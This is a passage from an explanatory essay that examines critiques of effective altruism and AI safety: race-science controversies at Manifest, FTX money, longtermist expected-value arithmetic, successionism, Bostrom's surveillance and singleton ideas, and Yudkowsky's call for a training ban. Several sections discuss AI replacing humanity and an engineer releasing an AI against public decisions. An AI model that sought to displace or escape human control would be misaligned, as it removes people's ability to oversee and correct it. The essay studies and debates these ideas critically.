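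An attendee writing in Quillette (2024), a magazine that often defends controversial speakers, called the *Guardian* report shabby and described a lecture on calculus, a debate about AI and a night market for rare objects. No doubt most of the weekend was like that. The anonymous review *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* is more useful because its writer mostly liked the event and still agreed that it "platformed a lot of problematic people". The reviewer thought the *Guardian* was unfair to call the economist Robin Hanson misogynistic, and had seen no strong evidence that Lightcone had done anything wrong. But the reviewer also said the reporters had missed several people, and counted at least eight special guests with links to eugenics or to "human biodiversity", a euphemism for claims about innate racial differences.

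The eight made up about one in seven of the featured speakers, a large share for a festival about forecasting. According to the reviewer, they attracted attendees who had come mainly for those subjects and kept testing how receptive other people were to talk about race. Inviting such speakers can therefore change an event even if nobody lectures on the subject.

A Black attendee described something similar in a comment on Chen's post. They had nearly stayed away because of Hanania, and at the festival they walked past someone asking him why Black people did so poorly in so many domains. They enjoyed the event overall, and many of the "edgy" guests were very nice to them. But they asked other readers not to treat people who recoil from such speakers as lacking curiosity or rigour.

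Manifest returned to Lighthaven in 2025.

### The money from FTX

The lawsuit behind the *Guardian*'s headline was real. The court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), shows that FTX's bankruptcy estate sued on 13 May 2024 to recover "fraudulent" transfers. In law, the term covers payments that a bankrupt company should not have made, even if the recipient was innocent. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, was among the defendants because Lightcone operated under its legal umbrella.

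According to the filings cited in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, FTX sent a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October. It also put up a $1 million hotel deposit, which the filings describe as an unpaid loan.

Habryka disputed the implication that Bankman-Fried had bought the venue. He said that Lightcone had spent nearly all the grants on its offices and websites before FTX collapsed, and that the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone and was still held by the company that handled the sale. In a later account of Lightcone's finances, he says that FTX "never gave us money directly for Lighthaven", though it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Given the deposit, this is slightly overstated, but the hotel cost $16.5 million and about $6 million more to renovate, so any contribution from FTX was small.

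By November 2024 Lightcone had settled the case. It returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and another backer helped with $1.7 million.

The *Guardian* corrected one factual error in the report, but the larger problem is that the headline joins two largely unrelated stories. Whether Lightcone owed money to FTX's creditors has no bearing on whether anyone at Lighthaven was racist, and FTX's last payment came about twenty months before the 2024 festival. Manifest relied on ticket sales and corporate sponsors. Chen says it received no money from effective altruist funders, and guesses that 15–25% of attendees would call themselves effective altruists.

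### What guilt by association can show

All three incidents invite an argument from association, which infers what people believe or want from the company they keep. Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Hudson, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people treat attending a conference with Hanania as a sign that you don't think he is too bad. Hudson argues that this inference has some merit if you know people will make it and go anyway. The inference is stronger for an organiser than for a guest, since the organiser chose the speakers.

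One way to judge an association is to ask how much more likely it would be if the accusation were true than if it were false. Inviting Hanania again after a public row is very strong evidence that Manifest's organisers tolerate people with a record of racism, because organisers who did not tolerate such people would have been very unlikely to do it. But the invitation is almost no evidence that AI safety researchers are pursuing eugenics, since organisers who love prediction markets and do not mind a scandal would have invited him whatever the researchers were working on.

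It also matters how closely the accused are connected to the offence. Yudkowsky and several other AI safety researchers were featured speakers at Manifest, but their work is linked to Hanania's old articles only because a company invited them and him to the same festival. That connection is real, but it isn't evidence about their research.

Habryka's own description of Lighthaven offers better evidence of a connection with eugenics, at least of the liberal kind. He lists six people the campus supports long-term, including Gene Smith, who co-wrote *How to Make Superbabies*. An institution that considers itself responsible for the health of the AI safety community therefore also supports someone who campaigns for genetic enhancement. Smith argues for this openly and wants parents to choose it voluntarily. People can reasonably object to that position, but it differs greatly from the views in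 Hanania's pseudonymous articles, and even more from those of *Nya Dagbladet*.

The critics answer, with good reason, that they are not relying on any single incident. In the months after Manifest, one effective altruist described the same three cases and accepted that each might have an innocent explanation, but argued that the movement would still have to explain why it kept needing one. None of the writer's other communities had had repeated scandals over race science.

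Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute and Manifold made their decisions separately, and the institute has always been somewhat apart from effective altruism. Similar trouble in separate places is more worrying than trouble caused by one bad manager, whom the movement could have removed. It suggests shared habits, such as assuming that an accusation of racism is probably exaggerated and treating a willingness to say shocking things as a sign of an independent mind. Both habits are visible in Tegmark's explanation and in Chen's.

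Nobody has measured how unusual these incidents are, which weakens the evidence. Critics and journalists have searched these circles, including an email archive from the 1990s, far more thoroughly than they search most communities. Universities also invite speakers whom other academics find obnoxious, and one reply to the essay recommended that effective altruism do the same and let readers vote down bad posts. Another effective altruist objected that a social movement is not a university debate, and that people need no expertise to join a movement.

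The essay proposed that the forum ban discussion of racial differences in intelligence, that leading organisations disavow the subject, and that funders avoid people associated with it. Its most persuasive argument was that race and IQ have no bearing on malaria, chickens or AI alignment, so a movement that keeps returning to them cannot say that its mission requires it. Effective altruists who want to prove that they can discuss uncomfortable ideas have plenty that are relevant to their work, such as whether insects suffer or whether it might be better for China to win the AI race.

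Tolerating controversial guests also keeps some people away, which organisers can't easily see. Manifest's attendees gave it an average of 9.0 out of 10 when Chen's team asked whether they would recommend it to a friend, but the survey left out everyone who had decided not to come. One of them, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, would normally have been enthusiastic about such an event. He wrote under Chen's post that he stays away because of the guests with "edgy" opinions, and that he does not want to help balance them out.

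## Does longtermism sacrifice living people to a technological utopia?

Some existential risk researchers also made the utopia charge. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published "Democratising Risk". They considered the study of human extinction vital but objected to its dominant school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". They said it rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

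Few people hold all three views, so Cremer and Kemp thought it dangerous to let the people who hold them decide which risks matter and how to respond. They wanted researchers to study how likely a catastrophe is without assuming what humanity should become. Bostrom's definitions show why this is hard. In a 2013 paper he counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A peaceful farming world that lasted a billion years would qualify, though someone who wants to prevent nuclear war may not consider it a catastrophe.

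Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some senior researchers had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. She said some of the same people had assured them that the community welcomed criticism. She did not name the researchers, so only her account is available. But a handful of donors funded most of the field, so researchers could reasonably worry about upsetting them, whether or not any donor would have retaliated.

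### The arithmetic

The reasoning that critics attack goes back to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which estimates how many lives a delay in settling space would prevent. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space around our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, and that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. If running a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, each star could support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10^38 lives.

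Bostrom concluded that making eventual space settlement more likely matters more than hurrying it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the total value. A utilitarian should therefore accept that delay if it makes eventual settlement one percentage point more likely.

The 2013 paper gives a more cautious estimate that leaves out space travel and digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

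10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^16

Suppose someone lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times the benefit of saving a million people for certain. By the same arithmetic, lowering the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would be worth more than the lives of all the people alive today, about eight billion, if one ignores their descendants.

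Bostrom did not recommend acting on this sum alone. He called his principle of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb, because people have other moral ends too. Torres often quotes his description of a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom suggests that perhaps people should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. The full passage sounds much less callous, but by his sum an existential catastrophe is still millions of times worse than a collapse.

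### Objections to the sum

Torres worries mostly about what believers might do with such numbers. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, thinks the numbers are meaningless. Many people feel that it matters how well people live but not how many people there are. Longtermists usually reject this "intuition of neutrality" and hold that an additional happy person makes the world better. Crary takes neither side because she thinks both wrongly assume that wellbeing can be added up from no particular point of view. She argues that you can't see what is wrong with racism, for example, without knowing its history and how institutions keep it going, and that a detached tally of wellbeing hides both.

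Her best example is climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Ord wrote that thirteen degrees would be an unprecedented calamity, but not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds it monstrous to care so much about whether warming would kill everyone or "only" billions. She also points out that climate change is already killing people, mostly in groups that have long suffered injustice, while MacAskill and Ord rank AI and engineered pathogens as more urgent.

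This ranking partly reflects where an extra dollar would help most. In 2021 philanthropists were giving at least $5 billion a year to climate work and around $200 million to all longtermist causes, so a donor could consider climate change terrible and still give elsewhere. Crary is more persuasive when she challenges Ord's reasons. He thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by destabilising politics, than directly, and she asks why that should make it less pressing. Ord's book partly supports her objection, since he writes that reducing such indirect "risk factors" can be as valuable as reducing a risk itself.

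Singer also doubts that the present is a uniquely important moment in history. He argues that helping people escape poverty is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future, and would be worthwhile even if it did not. Crary rejects this compromise as well, because she thinks effective altruism itself cannot recognise unjust institutions. She also thinks rich donors like longtermism because it lets them see themselves as saviours without asking where their money came from.

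In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks the physics of the technological utopia. He argues that Mars, the usual first step in plans to settle space, has poisonous soil, dangerous radiation and almost no air, and that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs. He thinks mind uploading, superintelligence and space empires all belong to an ideology of technological salvation, which reduces every problem to a technical one, promises an escape from death and presents the businesses of very rich men as the way to save humanity.

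If Becker is right about space, Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 future lives fails, but the estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth is unaffected, and that is enough for the longtermist calculation to work. A longtermist could also assign a 1% chance to settling the galaxy and still expect an enormous number of future lives.

That reply should make longtermists uneasy, for a reason Bostrom explained in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). In the paper, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return the next day with an astronomically large reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his wallet, and nobody has a settled explanation of why the same instinct shouldn't apply to a change of a millionth of a percentage point,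 which no one could ever measure.

### Constraints and moral uncertainty

The most common reply to the fear of atrocities is that a good end does not justify every means. Many moral theories include side-constraints, rules such as "do not kill innocent people" that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) points out that effective altruism is compatible with such rules, because people can try to do the most good using only permissible actions. MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations that justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice.

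This reply has two weaknesses. First, many people who accept constraints think they give way when enough is at stake, so that you may not kill one person to save five but perhaps may to save a million. 10^16 lives would exceed almost any such threshold. Second, constraints forbid harming people, not failing to help them. A donor who funds AI research instead of bednets violates no constraint, though some children die who would otherwise have lived.

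Sam Bankman-Fried is the obvious case of someone who took expected value seriously and did not keep to the constraints. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would take it repeatedly. The next year a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers, among others. Crary calls his suspected fraud a sideshow because she objects to longtermist philanthropy even when it is legal. But his case is better evidence for Torres's worry than anything in a philosophy paper, though ordinary greed or recklessness may explain the fraud equally well.

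Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty. Nobody knows which moral theory is true, so it seems sensible to avoid acts that most theories condemn. Whether moral uncertainty supports avoiding them depends on how you combine the theories. If you weight each theory's verdict by your confidence in it, the theory that assigns the largest values tends to determine the result. Someone only 1% confident in total utilitarianism would multiply Bostrom's 100 million lives by 0.01 and still count a million. Hilary Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that this method favours the total view, or something close to it, when the populations involved are large enough.

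Bostrom has suggested a different approach, an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. Delegates with 1% of the seats can't control the decision by claiming that a huge amount of value is at stake, although they may bargain for what they care about most. Whether moral uncertainty does much to protect living people therefore depends on the method used to handle it.

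### Chappell's defence

Chappell thinks that critics of longtermism have attacked total utilitarianism, although longtermism needs only a much milder view. He proposes giving extra weight to people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we do, while also accepting a weaker reason to create good lives. Parents think much like this when they love the children they have and are also glad that more children will be born. Across billions of lives, these weaker reasons can still add up to a strong one, so extinction remains very bad on this view. But Chappell does not say how much extra weight living people should get, and how much anyone should sacrifice for the future depends on that weight.

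He also objects to the intuition of neutrality. If additional happy lives have no value, then a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people alive today could make up for the loss of all future generations. Chappell finds both conclusions abhorrent. Most people would probably agree, though some would say they object to extinction because of the deaths, or the end of projects such as science and music, and not because of the absence of extra happiness.

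A longtermist can believe that miserable lives are bad but happy ones are neutral. That person would worry about futures full of suffering but have little reason to build a utopia, so longtermism does not always include the goal that critics attribute to it.

Critics like Crary say that effective altruism cannot see the need to change institutions. Chappell replies that if the evidence suggests that working for such change does more good than the alternatives, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. This assumes that people can compare the good done by a revolution and by bednets on one scale, which Crary denies. Chappell's best answer is that critics also have to make this comparison, at least roughly, whenever they decide what to do with their time.

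### AI risk without future generations

The case for AI safety can also rest on people alive today, who would be most of the victims if advanced AI killed everyone within a few decades. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

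A 10% chance that eight billion people will be killed is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Lowering that chance by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average. Saving that many with bednets would cost $3.2 billion, at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use. So a project that achieved this reduction for less would save lives at a lower cost than bednets, even if future people counted for nothing. Chappell cites Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is probably good value for people alive today.

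This argument depends on a reduction in risk ten thousand times larger than the one in Bostrom's calculation, which makes it easier to argue about. People can dispute it by saying the risk is much lower than 10%, as Franzen would, since he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. They can also doubt that safety work reduces the risk at all. If Gebru is right that such work helped start the AI race, some of it made matters worse.

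Someone who cares only about people alive now also has more reason than a longtermist to be impatient with a long pause in AI development to reduce the risk. Bostrom's longtermist can wait ten million years, but people alive now will die of old age or cancer unless someone finds a cure, and AI might help find one.

Some organisations make a milder complaint about priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to focusing solely on AGI when models already in use urgently need governing. Work on long-term risks and work on present harms can compete for limited money and officials' time. However, experiments have found little sign that hearing about extinction risks from AI makes the public care less about its present harms.

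### The people who would accept replacement

Bostrom assumed that his 10^38 minds would be digital, and his calculation doesn't require them to be anybody's descendants. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs that wiped out humanity might settle the galaxy themselves, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave nobody to settle it. If the AIs' lives were good, a strict utilitarian would consider the loss much smaller than "human extinction" suggests.

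Some prominent technologists appear to accept replacement for other reasons. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Musk, who disagreed with Page, has given their argument as a reason for co-founding OpenAI. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has said that AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession".

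Torres calls part of this outlook "digital eugenics". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) applies the term to people who want to do away with biology, either by uploading their own minds to computers or by building AIs to replace humanity. Torres's example of someone who wants to be uploaded is Sam Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve customers' brains for this purpose. Torres argues that a computer could run two uploads of the same person at once, so an upload would be a copy and the customer would have died.

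Peter Thiel also comes up because he hesitated at length when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, and he also said that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program, so even on Torres's account he is not a digital eugenicist.

As evidence of the replacement kind, Torres quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think "that it would be good to wipe out people". Lanier says some of them consider it unethical to have a "bio baby" because it might make them too attached to the biological world. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". These examples show that successionists exist and can gather for an event, but they are weak evidence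 for Torres's claim that the idea has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley.

"Eugenics" is also the wrong word for it. An upload or an AI inherits no genes, and someone who uploads their own mind is not deciding who else may have children. Torres links the two by arguing that the old eugenicists wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, while their supposed successors want a new species to dominate everyone. But if someone really wants all humans to die out, saying so is much clearer than calling it eugenics, and is a graver accusation.

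### Criticism from within AI safety

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, a leading AI safety advocate, made an argument that partly resembles Torres's. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) divides successionists into two groups. Accelerationists want as much intelligence and energy use as possible and see AI as the next step in evolution, whereas utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and might conclude that AIs would have more of it.

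Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because they have more influence in AI companies and their views sound kind. Utilitarianism gives no special weight to humans. If AIs turn out to be conscious and can produce more happiness than humans from the same electricity, the theory favours giving the electricity to them. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for a creature so good at turning resources into pleasure that, under utilitarianism, it deserves everything. Hendrycks notes that Shulman and Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary", which sounds more favourable.

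Hendrycks also criticises a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, in which such AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium," he writes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds would make the world so rich that people might like this arrangement almost as much as keeping everything, so the terrarium might be very comfortable. But Hendrycks is right that this depends on the AIs, or whoever controls them, honouring the deal.

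Hendrycks is less convincing about who holds these views. He cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These estimates are Critch's impressions, not survey results. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that link Anthropic's leaders to founders of effective altruism, but concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

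Hendrycks needs only a weaker claim, which is more plausible. Suppose the public votes to keep AI under human control, but an engineer believes that AIs with good values would govern better. The engineer might release one anyway, accepting some risk of extinction for the chance of a much happier universe. Hendrycks quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". It would be alarming if the philosophers in charge of a company's AI settled such a question privately, whatever they decided. Hendrycks's remedy is also alarming. He wants the US government to eventually block utilitarians' influence within AI companies, which would presumably mean asking employees about their moral philosophy.

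Effective altruists were surprisingly calm about the essay. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on their forum, called it well informed and said that the movement needed an answer to it. A commenter objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of impartiality. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", a theory on which you care about others according to how closely connected you are to them. This theory has awkward conclusions too, since people often feel more connected to their own sex or race, a point raised elsewhere in the discussion.

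*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a related complaint about the whole movement, that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future. Williams would rather see humanists in the lead. The ties are real, since the funders Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. A financial interest in an AI company is a reason to doubt someone's advice on whether to stop the industry, but it is not evidence that they want machines to take over from humans.

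### Why Torres groups them together

Many AI safety advocates campaign against replacing humanity with AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want this to happen and see it as the natural next step in evolution, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He wants governments to stop the AI race by restricting access to the computer chips it depends on, so it seems perverse to put him in the same movement as Sutton.

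Torres groups AI safety with successionists mainly because of how the field's terms are defined. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, calls the aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" broadly "pro-extinctionist". On Torres's reading, Bostrom introduced "existential risk" to mean anything that prevents a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Alignment means ensuring that superintelligent AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, so Torres concludes that an aligned AI would bring about the utopia, in which posthumans have replaced us.

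Some of the history supports this. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces early links between effective altruism, Yudkowsky's rationalists and Bostrom's institute, all of which had some connection to the aim of controlling AI. Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006, three years before co-founding Giving What We Can, and later wrote that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" might squander our legacy. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation also fits Torres's reading well.

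But Bostrom's original definition of existential risk refers to the destruction of intelligent life or of its potential, and Torres reads "potential" as one particular future. Ord objects to preserving humanity unchanged *forever*, which would take the choice away from later generations. Most alignment research today has a more modest purpose, such as stopping models from lying to their users.

Torres also uses "extinction" for two different events. In one, AI kills everybody. In the other, people gradually choose to change themselves until, after many generations, biologists would no longer call them *Homo sapiens*, though nobody has died because of the change. Yudkowsky hopes for a future like the second and wants an international halt to prevent the first. Sutton, by contrast, has said of extinction itself that if humans were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". Someone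 can still dislike both events, and Torres can reasonably ask whether people who refused to change would have any real choice.

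## Why are AI safety advocates accused of authoritarianism?

Critics who call AI safety advocates authoritarian usually rely on three texts. Bostrom wrote two of them, a paper on preventing disasters through worldwide surveillance and a short note on the idea of a single world decision-maker. The third is a 2023 essay in *Time* magazine, in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by governments with airstrikes if necessary. All three contain alarming passages, though Bostrom's also contain warnings that critics tend to leave out. The laws that AI safety groups have helped to pass are far milder and mostly require companies to publish information. A worldwide halt would need much greater powers, so the charge has some force against that proposal.

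### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out anyway, and extortionists, nihilists or people who were just curious would destroy many cities.

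The argument has four steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the hypothesis itself. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.
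2. Milder remedies will not work in every case. A general halt to research is unrealistic, other scientists will rediscover a secret, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. If a single person can cause the disaster, even halving the number of people who want to would reduce the risk only slightly.
3. That leaves two general remedies. States could monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. A system of global governance could compel states to cooperate.
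4. Both would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. So it may be too late to start once the danger is obvious.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers the possibility that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless preventive policing and global governance become much stronger. By "devastation" he means an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He concludes that there is a reason to develop both capacities, and that its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

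Critics most often quote Bostrom's description of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload everything for AI to analyse. If the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can send the police or a drone. Although the names sound satirical, Bostrom gives a serious cost estimate of about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He adds that a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued privacy too highly, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

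Bostrom also calls the hypothesis an open question and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against these measures. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

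The claim that Bostrom proposed putting a camera around everyone's neck is therefore inaccurate. But the paper is more than a thought experiment, because he concludes that the argument should make people more favourable to surveillance and global governance. He also writes that some added risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting". He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but an argument about monitoring the entire human race needed a much fuller account of them.

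The paper is mostly about weapons that individuals could make, and AI is a minor example. The most capable AI systems currently need enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than the glass and battery someone might use to make a weapon at home. Governments could regulate these data centres without monitoring people in their homes, at least while training remains so expensive.

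### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

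Bostrom predicted that a singleton would probably form eventually, and he also saw advantages in a good one. It could prevent arms races and stop one state or a small elite from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else. The main danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it and its subjects would have nowhere to emigrate. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever.

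He had already listed this danger as an existential risk in his 2002 paper, which describes a misguided world government that stops technological progress. He imagined a religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and used surveillance to stay in power. The paper lists a repressive global regime as a separate risk. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he worried that fear of AI might go too far and said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

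Bostrom fears world government but also sees reasons for having one. These views are consistent, because he thinks either too little coordination or too much could be fatal. But they do little to reassure someone who doubts that any institution could be strong enough to prevent every catastrophe and still be easy to remove.

### Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*

In March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

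He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. In its headline about these proposals, Vice reported that an AI theorist considered nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI.

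Yudkowsky meant conventional attacks on data centres, as he has said repeatedly, but some opponents have since claimed that he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He did mean the threat to apply even to countries that have nuclear weapons. He was willing to raise the risk of nuclear war because he thought the alternative was almost certain extinction.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He rejects violence by individuals, mainly because it would not work, as others would carry on if one company or researcher disappeared. He admits that a ban also rests on force, but argues that lawful force comes from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn and obey. He proposes gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international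 supervision.

Yudkowsky also answers the claim that such a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Instead, countries greatly slowed the spread of these weapons through treaties and inspections, without making ordinary people obey an international agency in their daily lives.

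This is his best argument, but the comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. The main nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas his ban has no exceptions. Airstrikes to enforce it would also depend on intelligence reports, which can be wrong, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* added that state violence is often unpredictable because governments make exceptions to their own rules.

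Yudkowsky does not represent everyone in AI safety. According to The Decoder, he dismisses work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour as a distraction from a binding global shutdown, but many people in the field do that work as their job.

### Rule by experts and billionaires

Critics on the left mostly object to who would be in charge. Cremer and Kemp argued that it is undemocratic for a small group with unusual beliefs to decide which risks matter to humanity. Torres has cited Bostrom's panopticon as an example of what longtermists might accept to protect the far future. Gebru and colleagues would rather have regulators protect people from companies than have philanthropists and AI executives decide what counts as safe.

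Torres once held a view much like the one they now attack. In a 2018 book chapter, while still part of the movement, they argued that a world government run by a friendly superintelligence might be the only plausible way to control dangerous new technologies. Because Torres once found this argument convincing, they may understand its appeal better than most people.

The best evidence for this version of the charge is an October 2023 Politico report that the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are unelected. The advisers could influence which dangers lawmakers heard about, though Congress still had to vote on any law.

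But rich people also pay for the other side. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A complaint that billionaires have too much influence over AI policy would apply at least as well to these backers.

### Fear as a business strategy

Investors make the opposite complaint, that AI safety advocates want too much government. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Marc Andreessen borrows an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of principle and bootleggers supported it for profit. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in AI risk, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulations that small competitors can't afford to follow, which would leave a few approved companies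 in control.

When Andreessen published his essay, Altman plausibly fit its description of a "bootlegger", someone who supports regulation because they would profit from it. In May 2023, Altman had told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and OpenAI could bear the cost of a licence more easily than a start-up could. But OpenAI soon lobbied against much milder rules, and by 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

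In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation, saying that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, and several US officials also made the accusation of authoritarianism.

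Anthropic could benefit from looking more responsible than its rivals, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable. But the main law it had just supported, California's SB 53, places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and mostly exempts start-ups. That makes it an unlikely choice for a company trying to crush them. The law might still give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals that had done less safety work.

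### Thiel and the Antichrist

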